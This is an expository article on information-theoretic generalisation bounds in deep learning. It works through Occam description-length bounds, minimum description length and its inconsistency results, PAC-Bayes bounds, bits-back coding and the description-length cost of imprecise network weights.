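# Description-Length and Compression Bounds on Generalisation in Deep Learning, and the Role of Conditional Mutual Information

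## What a generalisation bound says, and the information theory it uses

A machine learning algorithm fits a model to a finite set of examples, and people then use the model on new cases. The model generalises if it does about as well on the new cases as on the examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much worse it can do. One family of these theorems rests on compression. The idea is that a model can't have memorised much of the chance detail in its training data if it takes few bits to describe, or if it reveals little about which examples it was trained on. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, trace this idea to Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle of 1978, and credit its spread in learning theory to David McAllester's work on what he named PAC-Bayes bounds.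 *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) is a book-length survey of the field.

### Risk, gap and guarantee

Suppose an unknown distribution D produces examples, such as photographs paired with the name of what they show. A training set consists of n examples that come from D independently of one another. A learning algorithm is any procedure, with or without randomness of its own, that takes in the training set and returns a model. A loss function scores the model on a single example; for classification the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The rest of the theory concerns these quantities:

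- the population risk, which is the expected loss of the model on a fresh example from D;
- the empirical risk, which is its average loss on the n training examples;
- the generalisation gap, which is the population risk minus the empirical risk.

With the 0–1 loss, both risks are error rates. A model that gets 2% of its training examples wrong and would get 7% of fresh ones wrong has a gap of 5 percentage points. Researchers can compute the empirical risk from the training set, but they can't compute the population risk exactly without knowing D. In practice they estimate it on a test set of examples kept out of training. A generalisation bound limits it in advance, using properties of the algorithm, the model and the training data.

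In a few toy problems the generalisation gap has an exact formula. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, 2022) gives an example in which the algorithm estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance σ² by averaging n draws from it. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and a data point. The expected gap is 2σ²/n, or 0.02 for a variance of 1 and 100 examples. Half of the gap arises because the average is closer to the training data than the true mean is, and the other half because the average differs from the true mean. No formula this simple exists for neural networks, so researchers look for bounds instead.

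A model with a small generalisation gap can still be inaccurate. A classifier that gives the same answer to every question has an average gap of zero but may be wrong most of the time. The goal is a low population risk, and a bound guarantees this when the empirical risk plus the limit on the gap is low. If that sum is 140%, the bound is vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 100%. A non-vacuous bound can still be of little use. For example, random guessing has an error rate of 90% on a problem with ten equally common classes, so a guarantee of at most 95% doesn't even show that the model beats guessing.

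Both risks are defined on the same distribution D, so the bound guarantees nothing about data from a different distribution. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of medical records. People in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so a bound for a model trained on one population does not apply to the other. The same limit applies to language models. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can be perfectly accurate on new examples of complete worked solutions and yet fail on one of the subproblems posed by itself.

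The gap depends on the training set. A guarantee in expectation limits the average gap over all training sets of size n drawn from D and over any randomness in the algorithm. A high-probability guarantee says that the bound holds for the drawn training set with probability at least 1 − δ, so at δ = 0.05 it may fail for up to one training set in twenty.

The difference between an average bound and a high-probability bound matters to anyone who has just one training set. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, note that Markov's inequality converts an average bound into a weak probability bound. If the population error averages 1%, Markov's inequality guarantees that at most one training set in ten leads to an error of 10% or more. For a failure probability of one in a thousand, the limit is a vacuous 1,000%. A typical high-probability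 bound depends on the failure probability δ only through ln(1/δ), which rises from 3.0 to 13.8 as δ falls from one in twenty to one in a million. PAC-Bayes bounds are in between, because they hold with high probability over the training set but apply to the average over the models that a randomised algorithm might return from it.

### Why counting parameters fails

Classical learning theory bounds the gap using the richness of the whole class of models that an algorithm could return. For problems with two labels, the standard measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of m points if its models produce all 2^m possible labellings of those points. For example, the classifiers that answer "yes" only to numbers above some threshold have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point,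 but they cannot shatter two, because none of them answers "yes" to the lower and "no" to the higher. For a class of VC dimension d, guaranteeing a risk within ε of the best model in the class takes a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Large networks cannot realistically meet that requirement. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the largest possible VC dimension of a network with W weights in L layers grows about as W × L × log W, which is more than the number of weights. This result applies to networks of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Counting the bits used to store the weights leads to the same problem. At 32 bits per weight, an image classifier with 1.65 million weights takes up 53 million bits. If its training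 set has 50,000 images in ten classes, the labels hold about 166,000 bits, so the network has room to store them about 300 times over.

Networks of this size do use that room when fitting the data requires it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained such a classifier, a small version of the Inception architecture, on the CIFAR-10 image collection. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 86% on the test images, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and changed nothing else. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy fell to 10%, the level of chance. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network reached 95% training accuracy on about a million images with random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

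The gap in the random-label run on CIFAR-10 was 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has the same value for both runs, so it must be at least 90 percentage points for the true-label run too. The optimiser cannot be assumed to reach only a small, simple part of the model class, because it also found weights that fit the random labels. Rademacher complexity, another classical measure, quantifies how well a class can fit random labels, so it is close to its maximum here.

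None of this contradicts the classical theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that the theorems give a guarantee for every distribution at once when the class is small, and leave open whether a large class does well on the particular distributions that occur. They also point out that a class with few parameters need not be small, since the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, and infinite VC dimension. The two runs of Zhang and colleagues differed only in their data, so a bound that distinguishes them has to depend on the data, for instance through how much information about the data the trained model retains.

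### Codes and probabilities

The compression bounds use units from information theory to measure what a model retains. A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each object in a collection. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a, b and c the codewords 0, 10 and 11. A receiver can split any stream of these codewords without separators between them. If c had the codeword 01 instead, the string 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

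Short codewords are scarce, and Kraft's inequality expresses how scarce. If a prefix code has codewords of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, and so on, then

2^(−ℓ₁) + 2^(−ℓ₂) + … ≤ 1.

For the codewords 0, 10 and 11 the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so no fourth codeword can be added. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains the inequality by drawing each codeword as an interval, made up of the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions start with that codeword. Here 0 corresponds to the left half, 10 to the third quarter and 11 to the last. A codeword of length ℓ has an interval of length 2^(−ℓ). The intervals cannot overlap, because no codeword is the start of another, so their total length is at most 1. Conversely, given any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can cut off intervals of the right sizes one after another and read a prefix code from them.

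Applied to models, this means that at most 2^k of them can have a description of k bits or fewer, as Yang and colleagues point out, so 10 bits are enough for at most 1,024 models. The same counting shows that random data do not compress. A code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening a sequence of fair coin flips by more than 20 bits. In the random-label experiment, anyone who has the images can read all 50,000 random labels off the network, so, except with similarly small probability, no code fixed in advance describes that network in appreciably fewer than 166,000 bits. This limit does not apply to a network trained on the true labels, which may have a far shorter description.

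The code must be fixed in advance because, once the data are in, someone can always invent a code that represents the observed sequence, or the trained model, as the single bit 1. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that simplicity depends on the language of description. Whatever is short in one encoding is long in another, and nothing in a learning problem determines which encoding is right. They doubt that a theorem could tie the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation. The description-length bound addresses this difficulty by requiring the user to choose a code before seeing the data, and a poor choice makes the bound looser but not false.

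Kraft's inequality also turns code lengths into probabilities. If each object with a codeword of length ℓ is given probability 2^(−ℓ), the probabilities sum to at most 1. Conversely, any probability distribution P yields a prefix code in which x takes −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up, so an object of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Choosing a code for models therefore means choosing a distribution over them before seeing the data, which PAC-Bayes theory calls a prior. Because code length is logarithmic in probability, making a class of equally probable models a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to each description. Infinite lists can be coded too. One simple code uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the whole number k, or about 21 bits for the number 1,000.

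Information in theorems is usually measured in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. One bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.693, so a 1,000-bit description is about 693 nats long. This conversion introduces the factor ln 2 in many bounds.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy is the average number of bits that the best code needs for a random object X, up to rounding:

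H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads one time in five has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so a long record of its tosses compresses to about 72% of its length.

Anyone who builds a code for the wrong distribution pays extra. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected excess when the objects follow P and the code is the best one for Q:

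KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

Recording tosses of the biased coin with a code designed for a fair coin takes 1 bit per toss instead of the optimal 0.72, so the divergence is 0.28 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compare a fair die with a loaded one that lands only on even numbers. Describing rolls of the loaded die with the fair die's code wastes 1 bit per roll. The reverse divergence is infinite because the loaded die's code has no codeword for a 3. Similarly, if the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound gives zero probability to the models the algorithm returns, the divergence is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

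Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. A roll of a fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. Learning whether the number is odd or even leaves three equally likely values, or 1.58 bits, so the roll and its parity share 1 bit. Independent quantities share none. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, between the true joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), is the same quantity when a third object Z is already known, averaged over the values of Z.

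In learning theory the two quantities are usually the training set and the trained model. Their mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the model, which cannot exceed the average length of a prefix code for it. A model that always fits into 1,000 bits therefore carries at most 1,000 bits of information about its training data. Without a limit on precision, the mutual information can be infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou observe that even a single data point from a continuous distribution contains infinitely many bits. For example, the sample average of normally distributed data has infinite mutual information with those data, even though its expected gap was only 0.02 in the example above.

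The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose someone reports the parity of the die roll and is wrong one time in ten. The report then shares only 0.53 bits of information with the roll, and no later processing of the report can increase that amount. Similarly, rounding the weights of a trained model, or keeping only its predictions, cannot increase the information about the training set. The inequality applies only if the later step does not use the training data again, which excludes further training on the same examples.

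### What there is to compress

Different lines of work apply these tools to different objects, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. The most direct target is the weights, which a researcher can prune, round and encode. Another is the training run. A receiver who knows the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and the unlabelled inputs can repeat the training as the labels arrive, and so reconstruct the model without being sent any weights. The bits used to send the labels then describe the model as well. A third target is the training set. Some algorithms return a model that depends on only a few of the training examples, so the training set can be reduced to those examples.

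Steinke and Zakynthinou pair each training example with a ghost example from the same distribution that the algorithm never saw. Their measure, conditional mutual information, is how much information the trained model contains about which example in each pair was used for training. Recording this takes one bit per pair, so with n training examples the measure is never more than n bits, however many weights the model has.

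## How a short description of a model bounds its test error

The simplest compression bound is calculated from a model's training error, the number of training examples, and the number of bits that a code fixed in advance uses to describe the model. Researchers call it the Occam bound, after Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), *Occam's razor*. That paper shows that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations can also efficiently learn to predict new cases. Nine years earlier, Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, had proposed choosing the model of a time series that allows the data to be written in the fewest digits. This minimum description length (MDL) principle is closely related to the Occam bound, but it is a rule for picking a model, while the bound limits the test error of a model however it was picked. The model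 that MDL picks can be much worse than the best one available.

### From one model to every model in the code

Suppose first that someone fixes a single model before seeing the data. Each training example is then like the toss of a biased coin, because the model errs with probability R, its population risk, independently each time. The empirical risk R̂ is the share of errors in n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it falls far below R:

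P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives this by applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the number of errors. The expectation becomes a product of n equal factors, one per example, and choosing the best exponent gives an upper bound of exp(−n KL(R̂‖R)). Here KL(R̂‖R) is the KL divergence, in nats, between two coins that land heads with probabilities R̂ and R. It is always at least 2(R − R̂)², which gives Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for any other loss between 0 and 1.

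If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε, the gap is at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this limit is about half a percentage point. A test set of 50,000 examples gives the same guarantee.

The inequality does not apply to a trained model, because the algorithm picked that model for its low error on these same examples. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, each person has about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. A bound for trained models therefore has to hold at once for all the models the algorithm could have picked.

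The union bound provides this. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The code determines how much of the permitted failure probability δ each candidate receives. A model with a codeword of L bits gets a share of δ · 2^(−L), so the bound for that model alone may fail with only this probability. By Kraft's inequality the numbers 2^(−L) sum to at most 1, so the shares sum to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the result: with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

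R ≤ R̂ + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The bound holds for all the models simultaneously, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm returns. A model's bound grows with the length of its own codeword and not with the number of models, which can be infinite.

Langford uses an example to show that choosing a model using the data widens the range for its true error. A forecaster always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days are test data, an exact calculation puts the true error between 30% and 47% with 90% confidence. If they are training data, and the forecaster had a prior probability of one in ten (a codeword of about 3.3 bits), the range widens to between 26% and 51%.

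No bound that uses only these quantities can be much tighter in general. For any code, Langford constructs a learning problem in which some model's risk reaches or exceeds the exact binomial version of the bound with probability at least δ − δ². At δ = 0.05 this is 4.75%, close to the permitted 5%. The models in that problem make their errors independently, given the label. The union bound adds failure probabilities as if no two models ever failed on the same training set, which is nearly true in Langford's problem. But in neural networks, many settings of the weights give almost the same predictions and so fail together. If all the models in a code were identical, the half-point limit for a single model would apply to each of them. PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to randomised models, remove part of this looseness.

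### Models with no training errors

For a model that fits every training example, a ratio replaces the square root. Kearns and Vazirani, in a textbook chapter also titled *Occam's Razor*, give the short proof. A fixed model with a population risk above ε gets n independent examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The same union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code with zero training error satisfies

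R ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Guaranteeing a risk of ε now takes a number of examples proportional to L/ε instead of L/ε². Keeping (1 − ε)^n instead of its exponential upper bound gives a slightly tighter bound on the risk, which for large n is close to 1 − 2^(−L/n). If the codeword has one bit per training example, which is enough to store every label in a two-class problem, this bound is about 50%, the same as the error rate of random guessing.

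If some rule in the code is correct on every input, MDL generalises well given enough data. Yang and colleagues consider a learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with the data. The correct rule is always consistent, so the learner's choice can't be longer than it, and the correct rule's length can replace L in the bound. Using a more general description language that makes every rule at most C times longer raises the length term by at most a factor of C.

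The description may also grow with the data, if it grows slowly enough. Kearns and Vazirani show that if its length is proportional to n^α, with α below 1, the number of examples needed for a risk of ε grows as (1/ε)^(1/(1−α)). This is the square of 1/ε for α = 0.5, but its tenth power for α = 0.9. At α = 1 the guarantee disappears, because a lookup table of the training set has a length proportional to n and predicts nothing about inputs outside the table.

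### A worked example

Consider 50,000 training examples, as in the CIFAR-10 collection, and δ = 0.05. A model with an 8,000-bit description, or one kilobyte, has a gap of at most

√((8,000 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 100,000) ≈ 0.24.

If the model's training error is zero, the ratio form limits its population risk to 11%. Under the square-root form, halving the limit on the generalisation gap requires cutting the description to about a quarter of its bits or using four times as many examples. The confidence level hardly matters, because ln(1/δ) contributes 3.0 to a sum of more than 5,500.

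The limit on the gap reaches 100% at about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), or 2.9 bits per example. A network that has stored 50,000 random ten-class labels needs about 166,000 bits, so the bound rightly guarantees nothing about its test error.

At 32 bits per weight, 8,000 bits can store 250 weights, and 144,000 bits can store about 4,500. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained takes 53 million bits, which gives a limit of about 1,900% on the gap. A non-vacuous bound for this network would require a code that uses less than 0.09 bits per weight, and a limit of 24% would require less than 0.005. Rounding each weight to fewer digits can't achieve this, because even one bit per weight is far too many.

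Small models can have useful bounds without such extreme compression. Langford computed the bound for decision trees on a set of standard classification problems, using a code that records the choices the learning algorithm made, such as "second option, third option, first option". The bounds were non-vacuous on every data set. On some of the smaller data sets, they were tighter than the guarantee from training on 80% of the data and testing on the rest.

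### What counts as a description

The proof divides δ among the possible models in advance, so the user must fix the code before seeing the training data. Sender and receiver can also agree beforehand on the network architecture, the decompression software and a random seed that generates the starting weights. These add no bits to the description, provided that nobody adjusted them to the training data.

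The description must include anything tuned on the training data. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) search over several settings of their compression method and include the chosen values in the codeword. This usually raises the limit on test error only slightly. Picking the best of 1,000 settings adds 10 bits, which raises the limit for the 8,000-bit model by less than 0.02 percentage points. If a codeword does not mark its own end, the description must also include the codeword's length, L. Lotfi and colleagues allow about 2 log₂ L bits for this, or 26 bits for the same model.

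A model's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of its shortest possible description, meaning the shortest computer program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute this number for every model. Lotfi and colleagues still use a prior based on it, because any program that outputs the model is at least as long as the shortest one. They can therefore replace the complexity with the length of an actual compressed file, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

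Li, Tromp and Vitányi show in *Sharpening Occam's Razor* that a shorter code can greatly reduce the estimate of how much data a learner needs. They treat DNA sequencing as learning a string of three billion letters from random fragments of 500 letters each. A standard algorithm merges the fragments that overlap most, and its output may be about twice as long as the true sequence. Writing out that output letter by letter gives one estimate of how many fragments are needed. One can instead describe the output by giving the positions, in the true sequence, of the few fragments that determine it, which cuts the estimate by a factor of about seven. Nobody in the laboratory could write this description down, since it refers to the unknown sequence, but the theorem permits it because the sequence existed before sampling began.

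Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that the proof of the Occam bound depends only on short codewords being scarce, not on the rules they encode being simple. Suppose someone numbers all classification rules and decides in advance to consider only those with the number m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. Most of these rules are enormous programs. With n = 50,000 there are 5,133 of them, so 13 bits can identify one. If one of them fits all the training data, its risk is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Shalizi adds that a random list of rules with the same density would give an equally good bound. This supports Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that no encoding is the right one. In practice, though, the bound from such a list will be useless, because no rule on the list will fit the data.

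### Two-part codes

A model with training errors can still help to compress the labels. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model and then the corrections that turn its predictions into the true labels. The receiver already has the inputs. Rissanen's 1978 paper gave a general construction of codes from two such parts, as Roos notes in *Minimum Description Length Principle*. For two classes and a model with k training errors, the total length is

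L + log₂ C(n, k) ≈ L + n H(k/n),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels are wrong, and H(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The number k itself takes only a few more bits. An 8,000-bit model that is wrong on 10% of 50,000 examples gives a total of about 31,500 bits, compared with 50,000 for the bare labels.

The MDL rule picks the model with the smallest total. Minimising the Occam bound penalises complexity more heavily. For this model, lowering the training error from 10% to 9% shortens the corrections by about 1,630 bits, so the total falls if the model grows by less than that. The Occam bound falls only if the model grows by less than about 690 bits.

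### When the shortest description overfits

This difference does not always disappear as data accumulate. A learning rule is consistent if its error approaches that of the best model in the code as the number of examples grows. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) proves that the two-part MDL rule can be inconsistent. One version of the paper's learning problem has a good classifier that is wrong 20% of the time and infinitely many bad ones, each wrong 36% of the time. Each bad classifier reads its own feature. All the bad classifiers are right on 28% of the examples, and on the other 72% each has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others.

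A particular bad classifier fits all n training examples by luck with probability about 2^(−0.72n), so among somewhat more than 2^(0.72n) bad classifiers, at least one almost certainly fits them all. If the code uses little more than log₂ k bits for the k-th classifier on the list, specifying this one takes about 0.72n bits. The good classifier's codeword is only a few bits long, but correcting its errors takes n H(0.2), or 0.722n, bits. For large n, the MDL rule therefore picks a lucky bad classifier. More data does not help, because both lengths grow in proportion to n.

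The same construction works for any error μ of the best classifier and gives MDL an error of up to H(μ)/2. The excess over μ is largest, at 16 percentage points, when μ = 20%. The Occam bound still holds in this case, because at 0.72 bits per example it limits the lucky classifier's risk to about 39%, and the true risk is 36%. Grünwald and Langford also prove that picking the model with the lowest Occam bound is consistent for every learning problem and every code that gives each model a codeword.

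The failure arises because the two-part code treats a classifier's errors as noise that is equally likely on every input. MDL is consistent if the labels are the outputs of some classifier in the code, flipped at random with the same probability on every input. The construction doesn't meet this condition, because the features of the bad classifiers also carry information about the label.

Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, study a more extreme rule, which returns the shortest program in a universal programming language that reproduces every training label, including the noisy ones. If random noise flips each label with probability μ, the rule's error converges to 2μ(1 − μ). With 10% noise, that limit is 18%, compared with 10% for the best predictor and 50% for guessing. Such overfitting is called tempered, as opposed to benign (the error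 converges to the best predictor's) or catastrophic (the error is no better than guessing).

The first half of the proof constructs a short program that fits the noise by combining the true rule with a pseudorandom function that flips a fraction μ of the outputs. A random function of this kind matches the noise on all n training examples with probability 2^(−nH(μ)), so a seed of slightly more than nH(μ) bits is enough to specify one that does. The second half shows that the shortest program uses nH(μ) bits to encode the noise, which leaves too few to record which inputs were in the training set. The program therefore deviates from the true rule about as often on new inputs as on the training inputs. It is wrong on a new example if either the program or the noise flips the label, but not both, which has probability 2μ(1 − μ).

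A longer program would have lower test error if it used the true rule everywhere except on an explicit list of the noisy training examples. New inputs would rarely match the list, so its error would stay close to μ. But it would have to store the listed inputs as well as their labels, which makes it too long to be chosen under the MDL rule.

For labels that do not follow this noise model, Manoj and Srebro prove a weaker limit. The error eventually stays at or below 1 − 2^(−H(μ)), where μ is the error of the best program. When μ is 10%, the limit is 28%. Their proof starts from a version of the zero-error bound that holds on average and replaces the codeword length with the mutual information between the training set and the program. A program that is right on every training example but often wrong elsewhere must carry information about the training set, because its output helps to identify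 which examples were in it.

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, cover the range between these rules. They multiply the model's codeword length by a factor λ and minimise λL + log₂ C(n, k). Ordinary MDL has λ = 1, and as λ approaches zero the rule insists on fitting every label. They determine the worst error that the rule can converge to over all codes and all data distributions, when the code contains a model with error μ. For λ between 0 and 1 it is

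1 − 2^(−H(μ)/λ).

Lucky classifiers explain this formula too. If bad classifiers with error q make their mistakes independently, finding one that fits all n examples by luck takes a codeword of about −n log₂(1 − q) bits. The rule prefers it to the good model if λ times this length is less than nH(μ), and solving for q gives the formula. For λ above 1 the lucky classifier keeps some training errors. The worst-case limit is then the q below one half that solves

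−(λ − 1) log₂(q^a + (1 − q)^a) = H(μ), with a = λ/(λ − 1).

The proof that nothing worse can happen starts from the Occam bound in its KL form. When the best model has an error of 10%, the formulas give these limits:

| Weight λ on the model's length | Worst error in the limit of unlimited data |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.47 | 50% |
| 1 (ordinary MDL) | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
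| 10 | 11% |
| growing in proportion to √n | 10% |
| more than 10n | 50% |

No fixed λ is consistent in the worst case. The limiting test error is highest relative to the best model's error when that error is very small. With ordinary MDL and a best error of 0.1%, the test error can converge to nearly eight times that. Consistency requires λ to grow with n, but more slowly than n/log n. Setting λ proportional to √n, which roughly matches minimising the Occam bound, reduces the excess error at a rate of about 1/√n. If λ grows faster than 10n, the rule penalises length so heavily that it can select a short, poor model regardless of the data.

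These are worst cases over codes, and a particular code can give a much lower error. As λ approaches zero, the worst code leads to an error of 100%, whereas the universal programming language of Manoj and Srebro keeps the error to at most 28% for the same μ. Their proof does not apply to the smallest neural network that fits the data, because their short program finds its pseudorandom function by a search that takes doubly exponential time.

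## PAC-Bayes bounds and the cost of imprecise weights

The Occam bound requires an exact description of one model, including every digit of every weight. Small changes to the weights of a trained network usually leave its predictions almost the same, so the last digits lengthen the description without lowering the error. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this extra length by giving a guarantee for a distribution over models instead of a single model.

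The user picks a prior P over models before seeing the data, and a posterior Q afterwards. For each new input, a randomised predictor draws a model from Q and applies it. Its population risk R(Q) and empirical risk R̂(Q) are the averages of R and R̂ over models drawn from Q. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the theorem doesn't require Q to follow from P by Bayes' rule. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) describe the prior as a reference distribution and the posterior as unrestricted.

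### McAllester's bound and its tighter form

David McAllester proved the first of these bounds in the late 1990s, and Andreas Maurer improved its constants in 2004. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

This is the Occam bound with the KL divergence in place of the codeword length. A tighter form, which goes back to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, is

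kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The lower-case kl is the two-coin divergence from the proof of the Occam bound. The limit on R(Q) is the largest value that satisfies the inequality, which can be found numerically. The tighter form implies McAllester's, just as the two-coin bound for a single model implies Hoeffding's inequality. It improves most on McAllester's when the training error is low. If R̂(Q) is zero and the right-hand side is 0.05, McAllester's form limits the population risk to 15.8% and the tighter form limits it to 4.9%.

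When the posterior puts all its probability on one model, the PAC-Bayes bound is nearly the same as the description-length (Occam) bound. A model whose codeword has L bits has prior probability P(h) = 2^(−L), so the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)) = L ln 2. The only difference from the Occam bound is the extra term ln(2√n), which is 6.1 for 50,000 examples and hardly matters for a model of thousands of bits. A predictor whose posterior equals the prior has learned nothing from the data. Its KL divergence is zero, and the bound limits its gap to about one percentage point at δ = 0.05.

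### The proof by change of measure

The proof replaces the union bound with the change-of-measure inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For any function f that assigns a number to each model,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f],

where E_Q and E_P are averages over models drawn from Q and from P. The inequality limits an average over the posterior, which depends on the data, by an average over the prior, which does not. To derive it, multiply the prior probability of each model h by e^f(h) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The KL divergence from Q to this new distribution equals KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[e^f]. A KL divergence is never negative, which gives the result.

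For the PAC-Bayes bound, let f(h) = n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), which is large when a model's training error is far from its population risk. The rest takes four steps:

1. For a single model fixed in advance, the average of e^f over training sets is at most 2√n. Maurer proved this for n of at least 8.
2. The prior doesn't depend on the training set, so the same limit holds for the average of E_P[e^f] over training sets.
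3. By Markov's inequality, E_P[e^f] is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Substituting this into the change-of-measure inequality limits the average of n · kl over Q to KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Because kl is convex, its value at the average risks is no larger than its average value.

The posterior appears only in the last step of the proof, after the one step that can fail. The bound therefore holds for all posteriors at once, so a user can search for the one that minimises it.

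### Getting bits back

The KL divergence is also a description length, as Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp showed in 1993 with the bits-back argument. Suppose a sender and receiver have agreed on a list of 1,024 equally likely models, and 256 of them fit the training data equally well. Naming one model takes 10 bits, but any of the 256 will do, so the sender can use the choice among them to carry part of another message. The sender reads the next 8 bits of that message as a number, uses it to pick one of the 256 models, and transmits that model's 10-bit codeword.

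The receiver decodes the model and uses it, together with the corrections to its errors, to recover the training labels. The receiver then repeats the sender's training procedure, finds the same 256 good models, and sees which one the sender picked, which reveals the 8 bits of the other message. Sending the model therefore takes a net 2 bits, which is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution on the 256 good models and the uniform distribution on all 1,024. In general, as Lotfi and colleagues explain, the average number of bits needed to code a sample from Q with a code built for P is the cross-entropy of the two distributions. The sender gets back the entropy of Q, so the net number of bits is KL(Q‖P).

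Symmetries save bits in the same way. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) gives the example of a network whose weights can be rotated without changing its output. The sender can transmit a randomly rotated copy and get back the bits that selected the rotation. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, also leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, so a sender who picks one at random gets back about 4,700 bits, provided the prior is the same for all orderings.

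Few compression programs use bits-back coding. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) describes it as optimal but often impractical, and suggests storing each weight with a limited number of bits instead. Computing the PAC-Bayes bound doesn't require implementing the code, because the bound uses only the value of the KL divergence.

### What precision costs

A continuous prior over a network's weights gives probability zero to any exact setting of them, so a posterior concentrated on one setting has infinite KL divergence from the prior. As Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) point out in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, researchers therefore have to add noise, usually Gaussian, to the trained weights, and this raises the training error even if the original network had none.

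For a single weight with prior N(m, σ²) and posterior N(μ, s²), the cost in nats is

KL = ln(σ/s) + (s² + (μ − m)²)/(2σ²) − 1/2.

If the noise is independent for each weight, the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual weights. The table shows the cost of one weight when the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training has moved the weight to 1.

| Standard deviation of the posterior | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
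|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.97 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

While the posterior is much narrower than the prior, each tenfold widening of the posterior reduces the KL divergence by about 3.3 bits per weight. The divergence that remains in the last row comes from the distance between the two means. It is still too high for a large network, because a million weights at half a nat each add up to 500,000 nats, and a useful bound with 50,000 training examples requires a small fraction of that. Most weights therefore have to be both imprecise and near the centre of the prior.

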